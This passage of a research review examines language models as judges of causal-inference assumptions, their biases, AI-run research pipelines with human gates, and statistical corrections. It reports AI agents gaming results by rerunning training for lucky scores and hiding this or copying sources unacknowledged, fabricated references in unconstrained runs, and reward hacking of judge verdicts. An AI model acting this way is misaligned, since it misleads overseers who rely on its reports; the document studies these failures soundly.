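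Cai and colleagues tried five extra instructions with ten of the judges. These judges rejected 40.2 percent of wrong answers presented without explanations, but only 24.4 percent of those presented with persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate with explanations to 30.4 percent, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5 percent. Warning them about the explanation barely helped. About three quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two small Gemma models, and the average for the other eight judges rose only from 22.7 to 24.7 percent. Hiding the explanation is a more reliable remedy, but the judge can't use any facts it contains.

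### The wording of the question

A defence of an instrument can contain only true sentences and still leave out the one route that makes the instrument invalid. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on a similar problem, using explanations that language models gave for denied requests. If a request was denied for several reasons, an explanation that names only one may be true, but fixing that one problem will not get the request approved.

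When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings hardly separated the explanations that would lead to approval from the rest. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, one judge, Luna, ranked a useful explanation above a useless one about 96 percent of the time. The two questions mean different things, so giving different answers to them is not an error. But the result suggests that asking a judge whether the outcome would change if the instrument moved and the treatment stayed fixed may be much more useful than asking whether the defence is sound.

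Models can give different answers to questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with logically equivalent maths questions, in which models' answers shifted towards whichever of the words "more", "less" or "equal" appeared in the question. A judge may likewise give different verdicts on an exclusion restriction depending on whether it is phrased as "only through the treatment" or "no other effect".

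### The order of the items

Language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a prompt better than information in the middle, and the way they process text can favour earlier material. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured the effect of order by having four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the summaries reversed GPT-OSS-120b's choice in 24 percent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1's in 53 percent.

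Position bias varies with both judge and task, so a judge that passes a position test on one task may fail on another. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small bias of 0.041 in that test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose whichever item came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first in both orders only once.

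The usual remedy for position bias is to present each pair in both orders and record a tie if the judge's answers conflict. This removes the bias but can discard a lot of information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that older open-weight judges reversed their choice in 55.4 percent of pairs on general questions, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. More than half of the comparisons therefore became ties. Position also matters most when the items are close in quality, which is when a researcher most needs help choosing.

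Most of this evidence comes from general tasks, although Bao and colleagues found the same instability when models chose between scientific hypotheses. Even a model judging a single instrument may see the options "valid" and "invalid", or a defence and an objection, in a particular order.

### Length and formatting

A judge can rely too much on length, which is a reasonable clue to quality because longer answers often contain more. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but had no better content. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

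Formatting had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 on preference for text with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content, and only GPT-4o was close to neutral. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, so readability explains little of the models' preference.

Other measurements of the effect of length disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on clinical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. Ansari and colleagues did not control the content of the answers, so some of the longer ones may really have been better. The closest evidence about scientific arguments is probably the InsightPro study, in which GPT-6 Astra gave ideas higher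 soundness scores after Liu and colleagues had expanded them into full plans.

Researchers can cut the items to equal length or adjust for length statistically. Both remedies risk penalising an answer that is long because it is complete. When Soumik cut good answers short, all five judges correctly preferred the full version at least 88 percent of the time.

### A judge's own answers and those of related models

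Judges also tend to favour text that they find predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. Better models also write better answers, so a judge that ranks its own answers first may simply be right. Ansari and colleagues separated the two by comparing ranks for the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

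The effect occurred even with the authors' names hidden, so hiding them is not enough to prevent it. Revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions. Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce the effect.

Part of the effect may come from shared belief rather than favouritism. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe will write that it is safe and will rate any answer that says so highly, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter baseline, which is how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model. The distinction matters little in practice to someone screening instruments, because either cause leads a model to approve its own proposals.

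Using another model from the same family as the judge does not solve the problem. Awuni and colleagues had four families of older models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's answers to general questions. No model judged its own answers, yet each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in answers from their own family as in answers from other families. Adjusting for these probabilities reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent, though that does not prove that they caused it.

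The much-repeated defence of a popular instrument could benefit from its familiarity in the same way.

Using judges from several model families helps balance such preferences, but the result depends on which models are on the panel. In Awuni and colleagues' data, 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes changed when the panel was not balanced across families. Models from different companies also share errors, and balancing the panel does not remove them.

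*EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that language models favour their own hypotheses. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each generated hypotheses about the Earth from pairs of NASA datasets, and both models then judged all 160. Authorship explained almost none of the variation in scores. This could also happen if each judge favoured its own work and the two biases cancelled out, but GPT-5.2 rated importance about 0.6 points higher than Claude did in nearly every comparison, regardless of which model had written the hypothesis.

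The choice of judge mattered far more, explaining 25 percent of the variation in importance scores. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that rankings are reliable even though absolute scores are not. This is doubtful for importance, because in their own data the two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.35 when the judges saw the hypotheses without details of the datasets. If the scores follow a bell curve, two judges with that correlation would put about 61 percent of pairs in the same order.

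### Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict

The reasons a judge gives may not be what produced its verdict, so they may be less useful for checking it than they seem. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program, and explain their choice. Each judge saw the same texts without labels, with correct source labels, with swapped labels and with an impressive badge that carried no information. The labels influenced both the verdicts and the explanations. Tapwal and colleagues also measured separately how explanations could change to fit a false label when the verdict stayed the same.

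Making the judge collect evidence first gave more stable results. It wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the text, could not edit them afterwards, and had to base its scores on the notes alone. This is a sensible way to assess a summary, but it is less useful for exclusion because the judge cannot quote a route that the defence never mentions.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested ordinary models rather than judges. Researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning to make it leave an expected item out of its answer, then asked the model why the item was missing. The paper concludes that models tend not to admit the hint's influence.

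*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning such a hint. It also shows that acknowledgement of a hint is hard to measure, because researchers use another language model to detect it. Human annotators agreed only 36 percent of the time when gpt-oss-20b reported an acknowledgement, and 80 percent of the time when GPT-4o did.

A judge's stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the verdict. For example, if a judge rejects an instrument and names another way the instrument could affect the outcome, an economist can check that possibility.

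Longer reasoning has mixed effects. Soumik found that asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points on general questions, but some other models had smaller gains that were not statistically significant. Norman and colleagues expected GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which are built to reason, to have position biases below 0.05. Of these, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-4o, an older model without such reasoning, also scored below 0.05.

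In the picture experiment, reasoning before giving a rating made six open-weight judges more lenient. On a scale from 0 to 100, wrong answers with a plain explanation averaged 69.6 when the judges answered directly and 73.4 when they reasoned first. The explanation raised ratings slightly less when the judges reasoned first, but their ratings without it were already higher. These were fairly small models, so the result may not apply to the best current ones.

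### A test for one exclusion restriction

A researcher could test a judge on a single instrument before relying on its verdict. Take campus housing capacity as an instrument for the effect of college attendance on earnings. The judge gives the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of these statements is true:

- Original: housing capacity affects later earnings only through college attendance.
- Reworded: apart from its effect on college attendance, housing capacity has no effect on later earnings.
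- Reversed: housing capacity affects later earnings in some way other than through college attendance.

Each statement appears without an argument, with a defence of the instrument, with an objection to it, and with both. The defence and the objection should be equally long, and a model from another company should write them. When both appear, each comes first half of the time. With ten runs per combination, each in a new conversation, the test needs 120 verdicts. The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

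| | No argument | Defence | Objection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 78 | 35 | 52 |
| Reworded | 56 | 75 | 34 | 50 |
| Reversed | 58 | 42 | 75 | 62 |

The original and reversed statements contradict each other, so their probabilities should add up to 100. Without an argument, they add up to 118 and the judge rates both as more likely true than false, so it evidently tends to agree with whatever it reads. Averaging the original score with 100 minus the reversed score removes this tendency and gives (60 + 42) / 2 = 51. The same calculation gives 68 with the defence and 30 with the objection.

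The rewording changed the score by only 4 points, which could be chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a margin of error of about 5 points. The excess of 18 points is far too large to be chance. More runs would reduce the margin, but testing several rewordings would be more informative, because repeated runs measure only the randomness in the model's output.

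If the objection mentions that colleges with more housing tend to be richer, the judge may be right to lower its score, and the economist has a route to investigate. The defence should contain no new facts, so a rise of 17 points after reading it is suspicious. The economist could test this by writing a similar defence for a clearly invalid instrument, such as parents' income, which affects earnings in many ways. If that score also rises by about 17 points, the judge is probably responding to the presence of a defence rather than its quality.

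The researcher should count the verdict here as an abstention, because it changes with the argument the judge is given. A stable verdict would be more useful but could still be wrong. A judge that has no information about the link between housing and college wealth might still score the original statement 80 and the reversed one 20 in every version without the objection. A judge that always answered 50 would also pass every consistency check, so the researcher should confirm that parents' income scores clearly lower than housing capacity.

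## Failures in complete AI-run studies

A language model that misjudges an instrument does little harm if an economist examines the instrument before using it. In some recent systems nobody does, because language models choose the question, design the study, estimate the effect, write the paper and review it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that produced five papers this way. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions.

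### The HLER experiment

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether such a system works better under restrictions. Its system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), divides a study among eight agents, with tasks such as proposing questions, assessing identification, estimating effects and reviewing the draft. One run takes less than half an hour and costs about a dollar in model fees.

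In the constrained version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, did only the reasoning, while fixed programs prepared the data and estimated the effects. At three points, called gates, a human decided whether to pursue the question, whether to accept the identification strategy and whether to approve the study for publication. The human made the first two decisions before they could see the estimates. In the unconstrained version, Sonnet 4.6 received the same prompts for the shared reasoning tasks, but it also wrote the code to prepare the data and estimate the effects, and each stage led automatically to the next.

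The main experiment had 200 runs, 25 of each version on each of four datasets. These were the UK Biobank, two modern Chinese surveys on health and ageing, and population registers from Liaoning in Qing-dynasty China. Another 80 runs tested the restrictions separately. Three economists or quantitative social scientists assessed every run, and the majority decided. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.67.

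| | Unconstrained (100 runs) | Constrained (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible with the data | 37% | 83% |
| Credible identification | 31% | 65% |
| Consistent reporting | 29% | 78% |
| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |

To pass on identification, a study had to justify its strategy and rely on assumptions, such as exclusion or parallel trends, that were plausible in its setting. More than a third of the runs did not pass, even with the restrictions.

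The reviewers also gave each failed run one main cause. Fabricated references or facts fell from 21 runs to 3, misreported results from 18 to 3, infeasible questions from 17 to 4, and identification failures from 15 to 5. Identification failures account for only 10 of the 56 failures that disappeared. Most of the others were errors that someone could find by checking a reference, a variable list or a regression table.

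The failure rate fell most on the Liaoning registers, from 88 to 16 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the restrictions help most with datasets rarely discussed in a model's training text, and a PubMed search for the Liaoning panel returned only two results. But the second least known dataset, the Chinese survey of older adults, had the smallest drop, from 64 to 20 percent. With 25 runs per cell, chance could explain much of this pattern.

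### Studies that a human withheld

The 16 percent figure doesn't match the rest of the table. If 35 constrained runs lacked credible identification, at least 35 had a serious defect, yet only 16 count as failures.

The difference arises because Zhu and colleagues code a run as a failure only if the study that the system approved or advanced has a critical defect. If the human refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, they code the run as a successful containment of failure. The failure count therefore excludes at least 19 runs with weak identification, presumably because a human withheld most of them. In the unconstrained version, nobody could withhold a study.

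Counting defects in the same way for both versions gives a smaller improvement. In the unconstrained version, 72 runs had a defect. In the constrained version, between 35 and 74 did. The count would be 35 if all the infeasible and inconsistent runs also had weak identification, and 17 + 35 + 22 = 74 if no run had two defects, though defects overlapped heavily in the unconstrained version. The restrictions therefore reduced the share of defective studies by at most 37 percentage points, compared with 56 in the headline result.

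The rule suits a reader who wants to know how many bad studies leave the system, but it also rewards refusal. A human who rejected all 100 unconstrained studies would have cut their failure rate to zero without producing any credible results. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many studies the humans withheld or how many of those were sound.

The failure rate among approved studies is also higher than 16 percent, because that figure includes the withheld studies in the denominator. The rate was 20 percent (16 of 81) if the humans withheld 19 studies, and 27 percent (16 of 60) if they withheld 40.

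The increase in credible identification, from 31 to 65 percent, is a better measure of whether the studies themselves improved. It is still imperfect, because reviewers who were not supposed to know which version had produced a study could tell when the record ended with a human's refusal. Reading the human's objection may also have made them stricter.

### How much the humans contributed

The 80 additional runs used the two modern Chinese surveys, with 20 runs for each combination of restrictions. The table shows how many failed.

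| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Model-written code | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The human gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points when averaged over the rows (approximate 95 percent interval from −1 to 41). The fixed programs lowered it by 30 points when averaged over the columns (interval from 9 to 51). The programs may have reduced failures more than the human gates did, although the intervals overlap.

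Zhu and colleagues also see signs that the two restrictions reinforce each other. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while removing them one at a time raised it by 15 and 25. The combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate ones by 10 points, which is two runs out of 20, and the margin of error on that difference is about 40 points. Zhu and colleagues rightly call this result exploratory.

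The counting rule favours the gates here too, because only a human can turn a defective study into a contained one. The published results of this test also cover only failures, so they do not show which restriction raised the share of studies with credible identification.

Even a precise estimate of the gates' effect would not measure how well humans judge assumptions, because only one of the three gates was specifically about identification. The constrained version also had approval agents, based on the same model, that the other version lacked. It is also unclear how the fixed programs helped, because coding errors were the main cause of only one failure in each version. The programs may have reduced mismatches between the estimates and the text.

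In one run, the system tried to estimate how a health insurance scheme for rural China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. A statistical test run by a fixed program found that the two groups had already been diverging, which made the assumption of parallel trends implausible. The model reviewers at first understated the problem and suggested that smaller samples might fix it. In later rounds, reviewers treated it as a reason not to publish, and the human refused to approve the study.

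Another run studied how urban employee insurance affects older people's use of outpatient care. It used a sophisticated machine-learning method, but people's insurance changed around retirement, which poor health can cause. The model's own reviews, rather than the gates, led it to revise a causal claim into a statement about association.

Nobody measured how long the humans spent at each gate or whether other people would have decided differently. The humans may also have deferred to the model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers randomly assigned each AI agent a preference on matters such as the outcome measure, then had expert analysts work with the agents. The analysts' choices matched their agent's preference 86 percent of the time.

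The unconstrained version included a model that assessed identification, yet 69 of its 100 studies lacked credible identification. The model may have flagged many of them, but nothing in that version could stop a study. The experiment therefore does not show how many of the 69 failures resulted from a wrong verdict by the model.

### Assumptions that nobody states

A study can also depend on an assumption that it never mentions. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write prediction programs for decisions about people. In one task, a child protection hotline wants to know which children would be at high risk if it did not investigate. Its records include many children it investigated, and the services that followed may have lowered their risk. A program trained on all the records would underestimate the risk children would face without an investigation.

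One solution is to train only on the children whom the hotline did not investigate. Let T be 1 if there was an investigation and 0 if not, Y a new report within six months, and X the child's recorded background. Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation. The method relies on two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step requires unconfoundedness, which here means that investigated and uninvestigated children with the same record would have had the same average risk without an investigation. The second step requires only that an uninvestigated child's recorded outcome is the outcome without an investigation. There must also be some uninvestigated children with each kind of record, which is called overlap.

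Suppose that hotline workers investigate half of the children with a certain record, choosing the more worrying half using details from callers that are not in the data. Of the uninvestigated children, 20 percent have a new report. Of the investigated children, 40 percent would have had one without the investigation. The program predicts a 20 percent risk for all these children, but the correct average is 30 percent. No amount of hotline data would reveal the 40 percent figure.

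When the prompt told the models to use this method, nearly all of them did. Six models tested in August 2026, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 534 responses with a suitable method but named a required assumption in only 13 of them (2.4 percent). Five frontier models tested in September (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) named one in 95 of 450 responses, or 21.1 percent.

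The scoring was generous, since a response only had to name one assumption and did not have to discuss whether it was plausible. Nearly a third of the frontier models' successes came from Opus 5.5 on the hotline task, where it named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses. However, the prompt prescribed the method and asked only for a program, so models that did not mention an assumption may still have been able to identify one.

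These responses contain no claim about unconfoundedness for a judge model to accept or reject. The judge might correctly conclude that the program works and matches its description. To assess unconfoundedness, it would have to recognize that the method requires it and then find out how the hotline chooses its cases, which the response does not explain. Judge models often overlook missing information, and in Litvak's test every error that all the systems missed was an omission.

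Zhang and Coston's scoring procedure suggests a partial remedy. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, first identified the method and then looked for the assumptions on a list for that method. It agreed well with one of the authors (kappa of at least 0.86 in each comparison for the August models). A reviewing system could use such lists to ask about any assumption a study leaves out. But noticing that a text doesn't mention unconfoundedness is much easier than judging whether the assumption holds.

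When the prompt gave no hint about the effect of investigations, 57 percent of the frontier models' hotline responses described the problem but did not solve it, usually with a warning that the program did not predict what the risk would be without an investigation. Other responses described a solution that was missing from their code. With prompts that described the setting in ordinary language, 8.1 percent of the August models' responses made misleading claims about what they estimated, compared with 0.15 percent for the frontier models. A judge that read the explanation but not the code could easily accept such a claim.

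### Research that outside experts checked

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

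The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but their objections were basic. In the paper that scored 1, the agent looked for a signal inside a model that would reveal a change in its data. After a few candidates failed, it concluded that no such signal existed.

Wrong verdicts were not the main cause of these failures. Each agent could send its paper to a reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished document. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics could not support the conclusion about signals. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better experiments. They had also dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, after small tests, and they finished with more than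 half their model budget unspent.

Mistaken reviews may have contributed in two ways, though. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although other reviewers were much harsher. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own. The agents' own reviewing subagent was also too lenient, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the human graders firmly rejected. Kirgis and colleagues think better calibrated reviews might have made the agents change course, but they did not test this.

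The subagent's consistent rejections do not show that it can recognise good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models may design better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts on eight AI research problems with less than half the computing power. The 95 percent interval for its advantage in computing power is 1.15 to 4.37 times. The research problems were fixed in advance and the model could learn from the results of its experiments, but neither condition helps much with an assumption that no experiment in the study can test.

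*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a project in which agents misrepresented their results. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

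Both agents made their methods look better by repeating nearly identical training runs in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". On average, the best of ten runs with the same method scores 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new their methods were. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, scored higher with a partial copy of the human method but did not acknowledge its source.

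No judge model caused these failures, but one could have made them worse by approving the write-ups. The reruns were visible in the agents' transcripts, which reviewers often cannot get. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83 percent of the 24 AI research systems they examined had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

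Automated checkers are getting much better at finding errors in finished papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on policy evaluations, which AI can now produce from start to finish. The first reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in the part of the test with a single error per paper. The test uses a catalogue of known kinds of error, so checkers may not do as well at finding a path from instrument to outcome that nobody has described.

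### Verdicts that guide a search

An AI system that revises and resubmits a rejected study gives the judge more chances to accept it wrongly. Suppose the judge accepts 30 percent of invalid instruments, as in the earlier screening example, and the system rewrites the defence after each rejection. If every version had an independent 30 percent chance of acceptance, 83 percent of invalid instruments would pass within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Real attempts are not independent, because the instrument stays the same. But Cai and colleagues found that judges become more lenient when they read a plausible explanation, so a new defence can sometimes reverse a correct rejection.

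Zhu and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that a wider search needs more human attention at the gates. A researcher divides a fixed amount of attention between a gate and general oversight. The best share for the gate is

share = (1/A) × ln(χ × n × A / Z)

where n is the number of candidates, A and Z measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general oversight, and χ is higher when the candidates are more alike in quality. With A = 5, Z = 1 and χ = 2, going from 2 to 10 candidates raises the share from 60 to 92 percent. The conclusion is reasonable, but it follows from an assumption that every additional candidate makes the work harder to coordinate. The experiment did not vary the number of candidates or estimate any of these quantities.

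### Verdicts as a training reward

Training on verdicts goes further than searching with them, because it changes what the model proposes in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward. A common version penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

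new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the judge's score is the sum of the output's real merit and the judge's error, and that both follow a bell curve. Let V be the variance of merit, W the variance of the error, and C the covariance between them. Training then changes the averages as follows:

change in merit = (V + C) / β

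change in error = (W + C) / β

If merit has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error has a standard deviation of 1, the two are unrelated and β is 1, the average score rises by 1.25 points, but average merit rises by only 0.25. If the judge tends to overrate weak proposals, so that C is −0.3, the average score still rises by 0.65 points, but average merit falls by 0.05.

A model trained on a judge's verdicts could learn to propose obscure instrumental variables with persuasive defences, because the judge would have difficulty identifying another way they could affect the outcome. In the study by Palta and colleagues, favourable arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers more than those of correct ones.

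This problem is a prediction from the arithmetic. Neither the HLER experiment nor the projects that outside experts checked involved training a model on verdicts about its research. Epoch AI's agents came closest to showing the problem when they raised their scores without improving their methods. But those scores came from benchmarks, and the agents raised them by selecting lucky runs. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could speed up progress by serving as a training reward, but say they could not establish how accurate their reviewers were.

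Reinforcement learning and automated search have worked well where a program can check the result. For example, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues describe FunSearch, which found new mathematical results by having a language model write programs and keeping those that scored well when run. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a complete research loop, only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

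A developer who trained a model to propose instruments would need to check it with a measure not used in training. New ratings from economists could reveal that the judge's scores were rising faster than the economists'. A second judge model would be a weaker check, because its errors would probably overlap with the first judge's. If the trained model learned to exploit a flaw that both the judge and the economists miss, the economists' ratings would rise along with the judge's.

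## Correcting verdicts with expert labels and sensitivity analysis

Economists can estimate how far off a judge model's scores are by rating a small random sample of candidate instruments. They can then use the gap between their scores and the judge's to correct the judge's average over a much longer list. This works well for averages, but for a single instrument it is often more useful to ask how badly the assumption might fail than whether it holds.

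### A thousand verdicts and fifty labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements, or labels. For an average, the estimate is

judge's mean on all items + mean of (expert − judge) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge model scores 1,000 instruments from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.4. Economists score a random sample of 50 and their mean is 2.9. The judge's mean on the same 50 is 3.5, which is 0.6 higher than the economists' mean. Subtracting this gap from the judge's mean for all 1,000 gives a corrected estimate of 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8. This is slightly below the economists' mean of 2.9 because the judge's scores suggest that the sample was a little better than the full list.

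The standard error is approximately

√(s²/n + t²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps, n the number of labels, t the standard deviation of the judge's scores and N the number of items the judge scored. If s is 0.71 and t is 0.70, the standard error is √(0.0101 + 0.0005) = 0.10, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 3.0. With a standard deviation of 1.0 in the economists' scores, their 50 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.14. The judge's uncorrected mean has a standard error of only 0.02, so its interval of 3.36 to 3.44 is very narrow and in the wrong place.

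A judge that is always too lenient by the same amount is easy to correct, because a few labels are enough to reveal the gap. Erratic judges are harder to correct. If the judge's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 and a correlation of only 0.2 with the economists' scores, the standard error would be about 0.18, which is larger than if we ignored the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge according to how well it predicts the labels, so a useless judge gets almost no weight. This weighting typically made the intervals 35 to 55 percent narrower than the original method did in the simulations of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), where the judges were right 60 to 80 percent of the time.

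The correction requires a random sample, but not a good judge. Han's 70 rated instruments would not qualify as a random sample of the 6,000 later candidates, since they all came from one prompting strategy. The judge must also be developed without the labels used to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train and correct the judge makes its errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal prompt changes made after looking at disagreements as a violation.

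### How many labels a judge can save

Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels the economists would have needed to get the same precision without the judge:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores. The table applies the formula to 50 labels.

| Correlation with experts | Effective labels, 1,000 verdicts | Effective labels, unlimited verdicts |
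|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 57 | 57 |
| 0.59 | 75 | 77 |
| 0.70 | 94 | 98 |
| 0.90 | 217 | 263 |

The first correlation is the highest Bao and colleagues found between judges and scientists, and the second is the one Liu and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra. Even GPT-6 Astra would add the equivalent of only about 25 expert labels. Having the judge score a million more items would hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty is over how large the judge's error is, and only more expert labels can reduce that uncertainty.

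*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of expert labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). It also proves that this factor is at most two when a judge assesses a language model that is right at least as often as the judge is. The same algebra applies to a list of instruments, where the judge can at most double the effective number of labels if it agrees with the experts no more often than a program that always gives the most common verdict.

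This limit applies to the judge in the earlier screening example. It accepts 16 of 20 valid instruments and 24 of 80 invalid ones, so it is right 72 percent of the time, while a program that rejected everything would be right 80 percent of the time. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.41, so they can increase the value of the labels by a factor of at most 1.2. The judge could still help pick which candidates to examine first, but it is little help in estimating how many are valid.

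A high agreement rate does not guarantee any savings, because two raters who reject nearly everything will agree on most items by chance.

In tests by Dorner and colleagues, judges from 2024 rarely saved more than half the labels, and did so only when they assessed much weaker models. Better judges can exceed the limit of two. A judge that made a quarter as many errors as the program with the constant verdict would have a limit of eight. But errors are measured against the expert labels, so a low error rate is hard to reach when the experts disagree with each other.

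Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2. A ρ² of 0.4 increases the value of the labels by about half. GPT-6 Astra has a ρ² of 0.35 for research ideas, and the highest ρ² in the survey by Bao and colleagues is 0.12. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each group a researcher wants to compare, and refuses to calculate corrected results from fewer than 15.

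*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of labels in advance. By the formula above, matching the precision of 100 labels on a list of 1,000 would take 54 labels if the correlation were 0.70 and 89 if it were 0.35. Researchers who treated the judge's scores as labels would plan to collect far too few expert labels.

### Comparing two groups of candidates

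Researchers often want to know which of two groups is better, for example which prompting strategy produces more valid instruments. The judge's bias cancels out of this comparison only if it is the same for both groups.

Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the groups did not really differ and ran ordinary statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement between the judge and humans was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced false findings, but a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37 percent. A judge with little random error can agree closely with people and still slightly favour one group, and the less random error there is, the more likely that bias is to show up as a statistically significant difference.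 With corrected scores, the false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent.

It is tempting to save money by measuring the judge's error on one group and applying the same correction to the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong with a standard correction for yes-or-no verdicts:

share valid = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / J

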